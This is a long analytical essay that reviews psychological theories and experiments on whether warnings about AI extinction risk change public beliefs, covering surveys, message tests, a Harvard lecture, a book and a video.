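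Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis included a measure of participants' fear. In those samples the messages raised fear by one standard deviation (d = 1.00), over three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So it seems much easier to frighten people than to persuade them. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses the work of the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that emotions directly affect thinking more than behaviour. So we can't tell what someone will do just from knowing that they are afraid.

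Evidence on how fear appeals affect behaviour is scarce even in health research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people were vaccinated against tetanus.

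### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In this theory, people respond immediately to a reminder of death by arguing with the information or putting it out of mind. Once they have stopped consciously thinking about death, they become more attached to their existing values and to whatever gives them self-esteem.

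Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message about AI as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers these defences, so that most people notice it and then dismiss it. They even suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such messages. That is hard to reconcile with a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. People who could not engage with the idea at all would presumably have said they weren't concerned.

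The evidence for the theory itself is also in doubt. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death while others write about something else, and then everyone judges an essay that praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that participants who wrote about death will defend their country more strongly. Many Labs 4, in which many laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments, did not reproduce this effect. The failed replication concerned a central finding, though it doesn't refute the whole theory by itself.

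Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory in a setting closer to public warnings and found no statistical support for three predictions drawn from it. Of their 248 samples, 89 had seen messages that explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death makes a message more effective when it recommends something good for self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective when it asks people to give up something they value, such as a tan. It also predicts that the effect of mentioning death grows after a delay, when people have stopped arguing with the message.

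Still, the averages differed in the direction the theory predicts. On the day of the message, fear appeals that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. After more than two weeks, the effect of those that mentioned death was 0.35, though only 14 samples measured it. Mentioning death may weaken a message at first. But even the same-day effect was positive, so these results are poor evidence that people simply reject warnings about death, and a weak reason to tell speakers to avoid the word "extinction".

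### Dread and numbness

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards far more than death statistics would suggest. He and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they were. People judged a hazard as riskier, and wanted stricter regulation of it, when it seemed uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, a quality Slovic called dread. Unfamiliar hazards with delayed effects also worried people, and nuclear power had these qualities as well as dread.

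Superintelligence would presumably score very high on both. If so, people should want strict rules for AI even when they think a disaster is unlikely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported independent safety standards. This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, since respondents might want standards because of scams or lost jobs.

Slovic's later work on what he called psychic numbing seems to suggest the opposite. People often feel strong sympathy for one identified victim, but their sympathy grows little, or even weakens, as the number of victims rises. A warning that AI could kill eight billion people might therefore move a listener less than a story about one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a little evidence for this. Of several stories about AI harm, people found the one with an identified victim of an AI-designed nerve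 agent most compelling. But that story was also the only hypothetical one, and the weapon may have made it more gripping.

The same person can show both dread and numbness because they are different kinds of response. Slovic's ratings of hazards measured mostly risk perception and support for regulation, while studies of numbing measured sympathy and willingness to help. Ruth could rate extinction as the worst risk on a list, want the government to prevent it, and feel nothing in particular. Extinction by AI is an unusual case for this research because it has no victims yet, and the listener would be among them if it happened.

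### Fast growth and personal relevance

Trippenbach and colleagues give two further reasons why extinction warnings may fail, both more to do with thinking than with fear. The first is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. Experiments have shown this bias since the 1970s, and it affects even educated people who know about it.

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can do doubles every six months. It gains an hour in the first six months, and someone who expects it to keep gaining an hour every six months will predict nine-hour tasks after four years. The length will actually be 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, because it will have doubled eight times.

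Underestimating exponential growth could make a scenario like *AI 2027* feel absurd to a reader who would find it plausible after doing the arithmetic. If so, explaining the arithmetic should make the danger seem closer. But this bias only explains errors about growth that really is exponential. A reader may understand doubling and still doubt that AI will keep improving at that rate, or that greater ability would lead to a loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues also do not show that people who are worse at estimating growth are less worried about AI.

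Their second reason is the self-reference effect, the tendency of people to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In the usual experiment, participants recall a word such as "shy" better after deciding whether it describes them than after judging its sound or meaning. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people have trouble engaging with an AI takeover because nothing like it has ever happened to them.

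That inference goes well beyond the experiments, which are about memory. A person can remember a warning clearly without believing it. A speaker could also make extinction personal by asking listeners to think of how old their children will be in ten years, and the self-reference effect would predict better recall of what followed.

As support, Trippenbach and colleagues cite internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low through the major warnings of 2023, and for "AI regulation", which rose only in late August 2025, after news reports of suicides linked to AI. A parent can easily imagine such a loss. However, the pattern also fits the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and it might simply reflect heavy news coverage. If availability is the better explanation, real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face should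 make loss of control seem more likely, even to people with no personal connection to the incidents.

### A limited supply of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one concern grows, others shrink. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, use her idea to argue that fear of superintelligence could draw worry away from climate change. They call superintelligence a "charismatic" threat because films such as the *Terminator* series have made it vivid and easy to retell. In their view, some of the recent rise in worry is a reasonable response to what ChatGPT can do, and some comes from stories that provide no evidence about the danger. They don't try to estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves.

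The idea that people have a limited supply of worry could also explain why AI ranks so low among public concerns. Rents and war may have used up that supply. Rankings can't be used to test this, because when a pollster allows only two top issues, one must fall whenever another rises, regardless of how people feel. The Seismic Foundation's respondents ranked AI below climate change in 2025, so AI had not displaced it as a public priority at that point.

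Critics argue that people run short of attention rather than worry. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they point out, people paid less attention to climate change but mostly stayed just as concerned about it. Weber's own explanation, in the passage that Agar and Vilaça quote, is about attention, which she calls "small and very finite". If the critics are right, news about AI could draw attention away from climate change without making people less worried about it. Agar and Vilaça also accept that the total supply of worry might grow. Unless that growth has some limit, the theory would fit almost any result.

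### Predictions for warnings about AI

Several of these theories could be true at once. Researchers can rarely tell them apart with a single poll, but they could by running experiments and looking for the results in the right-hand column.

| Theory | Prediction for warnings about superintelligence | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extended parallel process model | More frightening warnings lead to action among people who believe in the remedy, and to avoidance among people who don't | Fear increases action equally in both groups |
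| Terror management | People dismiss a warning that mentions death, then defend their existing views more strongly | "Everyone dies" and "humanity permanently loses control" produce the same reactions |
| Dread | People want strict rules even if they think disaster is unlikely | Support for rules closely follows the probability people give |
| Psychic numbing | One identified victim moves people more than eight billion | Feeling grows in step with the number of victims |
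| Exponential growth bias | Explaining how doubling works makes the danger seem closer | People understand the arithmetic and don't change their estimates |
| Self-reference | People remember a warning better if they relate it to their own lives | People recall personal and impersonal versions equally well |
| Finite pool of worry | People who become more worried about AI become less worried about something else | The same people become more worried about AI and no less worried about anything else |

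## Experiments that show people warnings about AI

Since 2023, several teams have shown people warnings about AI and measured what changed. The strongest design randomly assigns people to read a warning or not. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the warning or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce. A cheaper design gives everyone the warning and asks the same questions before and after, so researchers can't tell how many people would have changed their answers without the warning.

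### Asking the same people twice

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, asked 500 American and Dutch adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. Each then watched a video or read an article about the danger, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fears or a 500-word explainer from the news site Vox, and answered again. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

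The participants also listed three events that could end humanity in the next hundred years. In reply to a reader of the summary, the organisation said that over 90 per cent of those asked for such a list hadn't mentioned AI or robots. Typical answers were climate change, asteroids and pandemics. After the video or article, 40 per cent of participants added AI to their list or moved it up.

The higher estimates are unsurprising, because someone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity, and is then asked what might end humanity, has AI on her mind and can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. No one in the study watched a video about something else, so these influences can't be separated from the effect of the warning. When testing whether a warning had worked, the researchers also counted a lower estimate as "no effect".

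Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. People are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed, and there was again no comparison group.

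Wilson also misread an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 as a "moderate" shift in concern. This statistic measures how much the results for the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people's concern. The differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.179).

### The argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher survey, in which the research group AI Impacts asked about 500 Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Unlike the other two, this survey asked for a second estimate after each person had read one of eleven short arguments.

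Ten of the eleven arguments were real. One of them, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and developers will make the systems highly competent. The systems would then gain enough power to achieve their goals, and AI would end up controlling the future at humanity's expense. The eleventh was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

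After reading an argument, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. Across the ten real arguments, the average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's rule, the 20 per cent who raised their estimate would count as successes, and the 15 per cent who lowered it would be left out.

The music argument raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact order means little. Many of the changes in estimates clearly had nothing to do with the arguments' content. One participant, for example, rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

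The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the survey, suspected that a button marked "less than 1 per cent" made a tiny estimate feel socially acceptable.

In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people whose answers it reports for that version, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that experiments with one-sided texts may overstate the effect of a warning in public debate, where someone usually answers it.

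AI Impacts' survey shows that a before-and-after study needs a dummy message for comparison. The Existential Risk Observatory didn't use one, so the 6.8-point rise it measured could be mostly due to persuasion or mostly due to something else. I don't think the survey shows that arguments about AI are useless. AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy" and did not check the analysis carefully.

### Longer warnings

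A longer warning might have more effect than the paragraph or so that AI Impacts gave people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study mainly about wording. They gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. The excerpts included a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. The analysis covers the 97 people who passed a test of whether they had understood the text.

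Participants' views of AI's impact on society became less positive, and they had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the impact on society, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if people's views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the factor was about 37.

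The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because loss of control is central to most warnings about catastrophe. With only 97 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change. The researchers also used one set of statements about control before the reading and another set after it, always in the same order, so differences between the statements could have hidden a real change. The result on safety testing has this weakness too, because participants may have found the second set of questions harder to answer optimistically. The result on society is more reliable because participants answered a single question about it.

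Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological studies, tested whether more detail makes a warning more worrying. In the October 2025 experiment, described by Travis M. in *Study Report*, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 dangers, from scams to superintelligence. About half of them, chosen at random, saw only a one-sentence definition of each danger. The others also saw a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence presented a scenario with a billion AIs, each smarter than the smartest human, and ended with the possible death of all life on Earth.

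People who read the longer descriptions were on average only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that the extra information made no difference. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because everyone read at least a sentence about every danger, so it compares long warnings with short ones rather than with none. The average also covers all 16 dangers. Most people have heard plenty about scams and lost jobs, so a longer description might not change those worries but still increase concern about superintelligence, where they have more to learn. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 for concern, though its average was still above "somewhat concerned".

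### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as spreading false information and reproducing social biases. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments.

The researchers ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of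 the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but the evidence for it was weaker.

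We can't be sure what this belief was, because Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can think that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting it to. They noticed the ambiguity after their first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

If the critics are right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The results were mixed:

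| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | p | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
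| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The p column shows how likely a difference at least that large would be if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests about three would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so the adjusted column corrects for the number of tests.

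Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause. A headline about AI ending humanity may make AI seem more dangerous in general. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in how much impact people thought present harms would have, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. Such a drop is plausible, because a biased hiring program may look like a smaller problem to someone who has just read about extinction.

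The third experiment didn't reproduce the drop, but it doesn't rule one out. The reported p-value implies that its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.18 points to a rise of about 0.40. The results of the second and third experiments also differ by more than chance would usually produce, so something else may have contributed. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and participants in that experiment rated one randomly chosen present harm, while those in the third rated all of them.

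Finding no consistent effect does not prove that there is none, because an experiment can miss an effect that is small or that raises concern in some people and lowers it in others. To show that extinction warnings do not distract people, researchers would have to say in advance how large a drop would matter, then show that their results rule out one that large. If they had chosen a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale, the third experiment's results on the question about impact would exclude a drop of that size, but the second's would not.

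The title of the article is therefore a little too strong. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments also don't test many critics' worry about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, all of which are limited. Participants who rate both kinds of risk don't have to give up one to attend to the other, and the questionnaire itself reminds them of the present harms. So these results can't show whether people have a limited supply of attention, but they make it unlikely that reading a few headlines about extinction leaves people much less concerned about bias or lost jobs when asked about them.

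In the third experiment, people rated the impact of AI's existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to that of its present harms. Taken literally, this would mean that they considered the end of humanity about as significant as misinformation. Psychic numbing might explain the result. The rating scale might also explain it, because someone who rates misinformation nine out of ten has almost no room to rate extinction higher.

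### Fearful and hopeful articles

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of a message, while a master's student at the University of Oxford varied its tone in a dissertation experiment with 1,200 Americans. The student randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might lead to catastrophe, either because people misused it or because they lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

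This is one of the few experiments on AI warnings in which people also reported the emotions they felt while reading, so the student could look for links between emotions and opinions.

| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | What helped to explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing AI as an existential risk | Fearful, then mixed, then hopeful | Fear raised it, but the fearful article was less credible, which held it back |
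| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hopeful, though the three articles did not differ significantly | Belief that regulation would work, the article's credibility, and fear |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fearful | Fear raised support and hope lowered it |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Fearful and hopeful, both with small effects | Fear and hope both raised it |

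The fearful article had its largest effect on how many people chose the highest and lowest ratings. In the control group, 2 per cent of people gave the existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 9 per cent of those who read the article. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third as large among readers as in the control group.

The result on regulation fits the extended parallel process model's emphasis on belief in the remedy. The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the danger, and its readers thought regulation would be more effective. But fear was also associated with more support for regulation, even among people who read the same materials, so avoiding fear does not explain the hopeful article's success.

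The model seems to predict that the mixed article, which combined a threat with a remedy, would have the largest effect, but it didn't on any of the four outcomes. This is only weak evidence against the model, because supporting a pause in a survey takes no effort and so doesn't require much efficacy. The student also didn't measure avoidance, the model's other main prediction.

The main weakness is that the study used only one article for each tone. The articles differed in content and credibility as well as in emotion, and any of these differences could have produced the results. For example, if the hopeful article gave a clearer account of what a regulator would do, it would increase support for a regulator whatever its tone. Only using several articles of each kind could reveal this. The student accepted the criticism when a reader raised it.

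The explanations in the right-hand column are less certain than the differences between groups. The experiment randomized who read the fearful article, but not who felt afraid. People who already wanted a pause may have been more easily frightened, which would link fear to support even if fear didn't cause it. The student also admits testing "too many things without robust hypotheses".

### Choosing between messages

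In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign group that had surveyed five countries that summer, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and had people choose between them. Campaigners usually want this kind of comparison, which is separate from testing whether any of the messages works.

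The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 screens of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each. There were 18 messages, so each person saw each one about 3.3 times, usually alongside different messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all participants, which gives a precise ranking. The method also avoids a common problem with rating scales, where people give nearly everything a high score.

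Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues infer that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can't show that, because people had to choose a best and a worst message on every screen, however good or bad the messages were. A score of zero means that people chose a message as the best about as often as the worst, so some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

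Suppose 20 people in a hundred would sign a petition if they read nothing, 40 after a message about jobs, and 34 after a message about extinction. People would keep choosing the jobs message, and the extinction message might come last on every screen, even though it added 14 signatures. One message would still come first even if none of them persuaded anyone to sign. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to show each message to a separate group, show another group no message, and count the signatures.

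The ranking also depends on the particular sentences tested. One mental health message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. The other two mental health messages averaged zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better or worse than the three that Trippenbach and colleagues tested, though they would have to do much better to reach the top.

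Messages about existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim that they did worst "across all demographics" overstates the results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, which suggests that people don't reject a message merely because the danger is enormous. They may find weapons easier to picture than a superintelligence.

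Seismic's own focus groups complicate its advice to talk about jobs. Participants cared deeply about work, but they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore choose the jobs message on every screen, sincerely say it would make her act, and then respond to layoffs by retraining rather than by taking political action.

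Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with Seismic's. Extinction headlines can strengthen people's belief that AI is dangerous and still motivate them less to write to a representative than a threat to their income does. Both studies also found that people care more about harms close to everyday life. This finding is better supported because opinion polls show it too.

### Minds, experts and a real attack

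Hou and colleagues' main experiment gives some reason to doubt that describing AI systems as if they were people, such as by saying that one "went rogue", changes readers' views much. Many scholars object to such language.

Researchers edited published explainers about chatbots and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest videos or products, into two versions each. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models. The researchers randomly assigned 718 people to read one version or the other. They looked at 13 measures, including views on losing control of AI and on who is responsible when it does harm. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the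 other.

This is stronger than failing to find an effect, because a Bayes factor can count as evidence that there is none. But the result applies only to immediate reactions to calm, fairly neutral articles about how chatbots work, which are unlike a news report about an attack. Hou and colleagues did not measure fear, and they point out that people might react differently after years of hearing such language. Still, the contrast with the Doomsday packet suggests that what a text tells people about AI matters more than whether it describes AI as a mind.

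Several experiments have tested whether people find a warning more convincing when it comes from an expert. In AI Impacts' survey, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective of eleven arguments at raising participants' estimates of the risk of extinction. A reader of AI Impacts' post suggested that this was because the argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, while the typical participant had started at 11 per cent. A figure that sounds alarming to a campaigner may have led these participants to think they were worrying too much.

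The consultancy Engagious also got disappointing results from citing company leaders. In the summer of 2026 it ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. The script for the first, in late July, cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

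By the second round, in August, much more was known about the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with the story of the attack, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The warnings had sounded like speculation, but now there was an example, and people began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

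This is what the availability heuristic would predict. It may also help explain why Quinnipiac's national results hardly changed between March and September, since an event can't frighten people who haven't heard of it.

However, the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no sample sizes and no scores for the two scripts, and no group heard the old script in August. The attack was also not the only change. The second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which could have made sceptics more willing to listen and would also explain why they started to talk about films. Engagious had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. A proper test would give half of a new group the story of the attack and the other half the executives' warnings, with the rest of the script identical.

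Engagious also found that people in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included requiring AI companies to report incidents and to have a way of switching their systems off. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison between rounds, and it matches the prediction from Slovic's research on dread. But the script had also covered jobs, privacy and harm to children, which would give anyone reasons to want rules.

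### How long the effects last

None of these teams reports following up with its participants days or weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long its effect lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half persisted here too, and if the whole rise of 6.8 points was genuine, the average estimate would settle at about 17 per cent. Nobody has checked whether the earlier finding holds for AI.

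Beliefs could fade as people forget the article or hear someone disagree with it, but they could also grow. A participant who dismisses a Doomsday packet in May might remember it in July when she hears that AI agents have attacked a company. Participants in these experiments also read or heard the material only once, usually because they were paid to.

There is even less evidence about whether warnings lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, the closest any of these studies came to measuring real behaviour, but did not report the result in their article. The Oxford student asked people whether they intended to seek information or start a conversation within six months, but did not report whether any of them had.

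Cost is probably one reason for the lack of follow-up. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If 1,000 participants are enough to detect a warning's immediate effect and half of that effect remains after a month, researchers need about 4,000 people to answer the second questionnaire. They have to recruit more than that at the start because some won't come back.

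## What happened when books, talks, videos and films reached real audiences

People in experiments read a warning because someone asked or paid them to, whereas a real audience chooses what to watch and can leave at any time. Campaigners can therefore learn more from a real audience's reactions, but those reactions are harder to measure. Publishers and video platforms can count how many people a work reached, and sometimes how long it held their attention. To find out whether anyone's beliefs changed, someone has to ask the audience the same question before and after, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.

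### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture in a Harvard series on science books. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, summarised the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent most of the hour answering questions from Greg Kestin, who drew on objections he had collected from colleagues. One objection was that language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

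Audience members answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, about half the audience, and calculated averages from the middle of each range.

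The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89, 29 people chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't move. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
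| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all, and who moved up.)

Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which sounds much more dramatic. The mean is a better guide to how much the audience changed, because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. A few people crossing 60 per cent were enough to move the median by 20 points.

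Random changes in people's answers can't explain the result. In AI Impacts' survey, where even an argument about music changed people's estimates, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them. At Harvard, nearly five people raised their estimates for each one who lowered theirs. Something about the evening raised people's estimates, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from a sense that a higher number was the expected answer. Kestin and Soares could have measured how much estimates change when nobody mentions AI by asking the same questions at a talk about a different book.

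The pattern among newcomers is what we'd expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since the experts had presumably heard them all before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two experts lowered their estimates. The comparison is also flawed because the survey waited until after the event to ask how much people had already heard about the subject. Someone who found the evening eye-opening might then decide she had known only a little, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

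People also became more confident in their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and weren't just confused. They may be right, but a good speaker can also make listeners more confident than an hour-long talk justifies.

The audience was unusual. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that development would be unimpeded, their mean estimate was 16.2 per cent and their median was 5. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the matched participants agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. People who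 choose to attend a talk on this risk are probably more willing than most to be persuaded of it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the talk persuaded them less than the others, the reported average rise is too high.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated. They are open about most of the study's weaknesses, and their counts are simple enough that biased analysis is not the main worry. Still, somebody else needs to repeat the study, because Soares was measuring his own persuasiveness. It also needs a second survey some weeks later, because this one ended with the event.

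### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, for readers with no background in AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explained the thinking behind the book's tone in *Book Review*. More cautious campaigners believe that moderation keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI believes that the public is sick of careful messaging and might rise up against AI if someone stated the case without hedging. Alexander noticed that each side says what it honestly thinks and also, "coincidentally", believes its own message works better as publicity.

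The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings don't show how many people bought or finished the book. One person in that discussion wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews, and another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. On Apple Books, 78 customers gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* an average of 4.7 stars out of five, but people who buy a book with that title are about as self-selected as the audience at Harvard.

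Informed readers disagreed sharply about the book. On its website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the book "sober but highly readable". Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk* magazine, found it more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She objected that Yudkowsky's conclusions had stayed the same since 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's behaviour by hand, even though AI had changed completely. She also thought that training on human writing might make AI systems safer, an objection similar to Kestin's.

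A MIRI employee answered her in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He said Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on how people would build AI, only on how capable it became and how hard it would be to give it the right goals. In the same thread, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee, speaking for himself, wrote, "The book feels like a slam dunk." He may be right, but he didn't offer a measure of success, and sales or reviews could not have shown whether the book had changed readers' minds.

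### A scenario and its videos

*AI 2027* presents its warning as a story, told by people with a record of good predictions. *Introducing AI 2027* emphasizes a forecast that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written about four years earlier, and suggests that a reader who overlooked the forecast's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. This record gives a lay reader a reason to take the story seriously without having to judge the technical argument.

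According to *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project blog post with the same name as the scenario, almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Some visitors read the whole scenario, but others surely left after a paragraph.

A video released in July 2025 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours reached far more people. *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, presented by Aric Floyd, dramatises the AI 2027 scenario. In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), the charity wrote that it was time for the wider public to join the conversation. The team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views, and by early 2026 the video had passed ten million.

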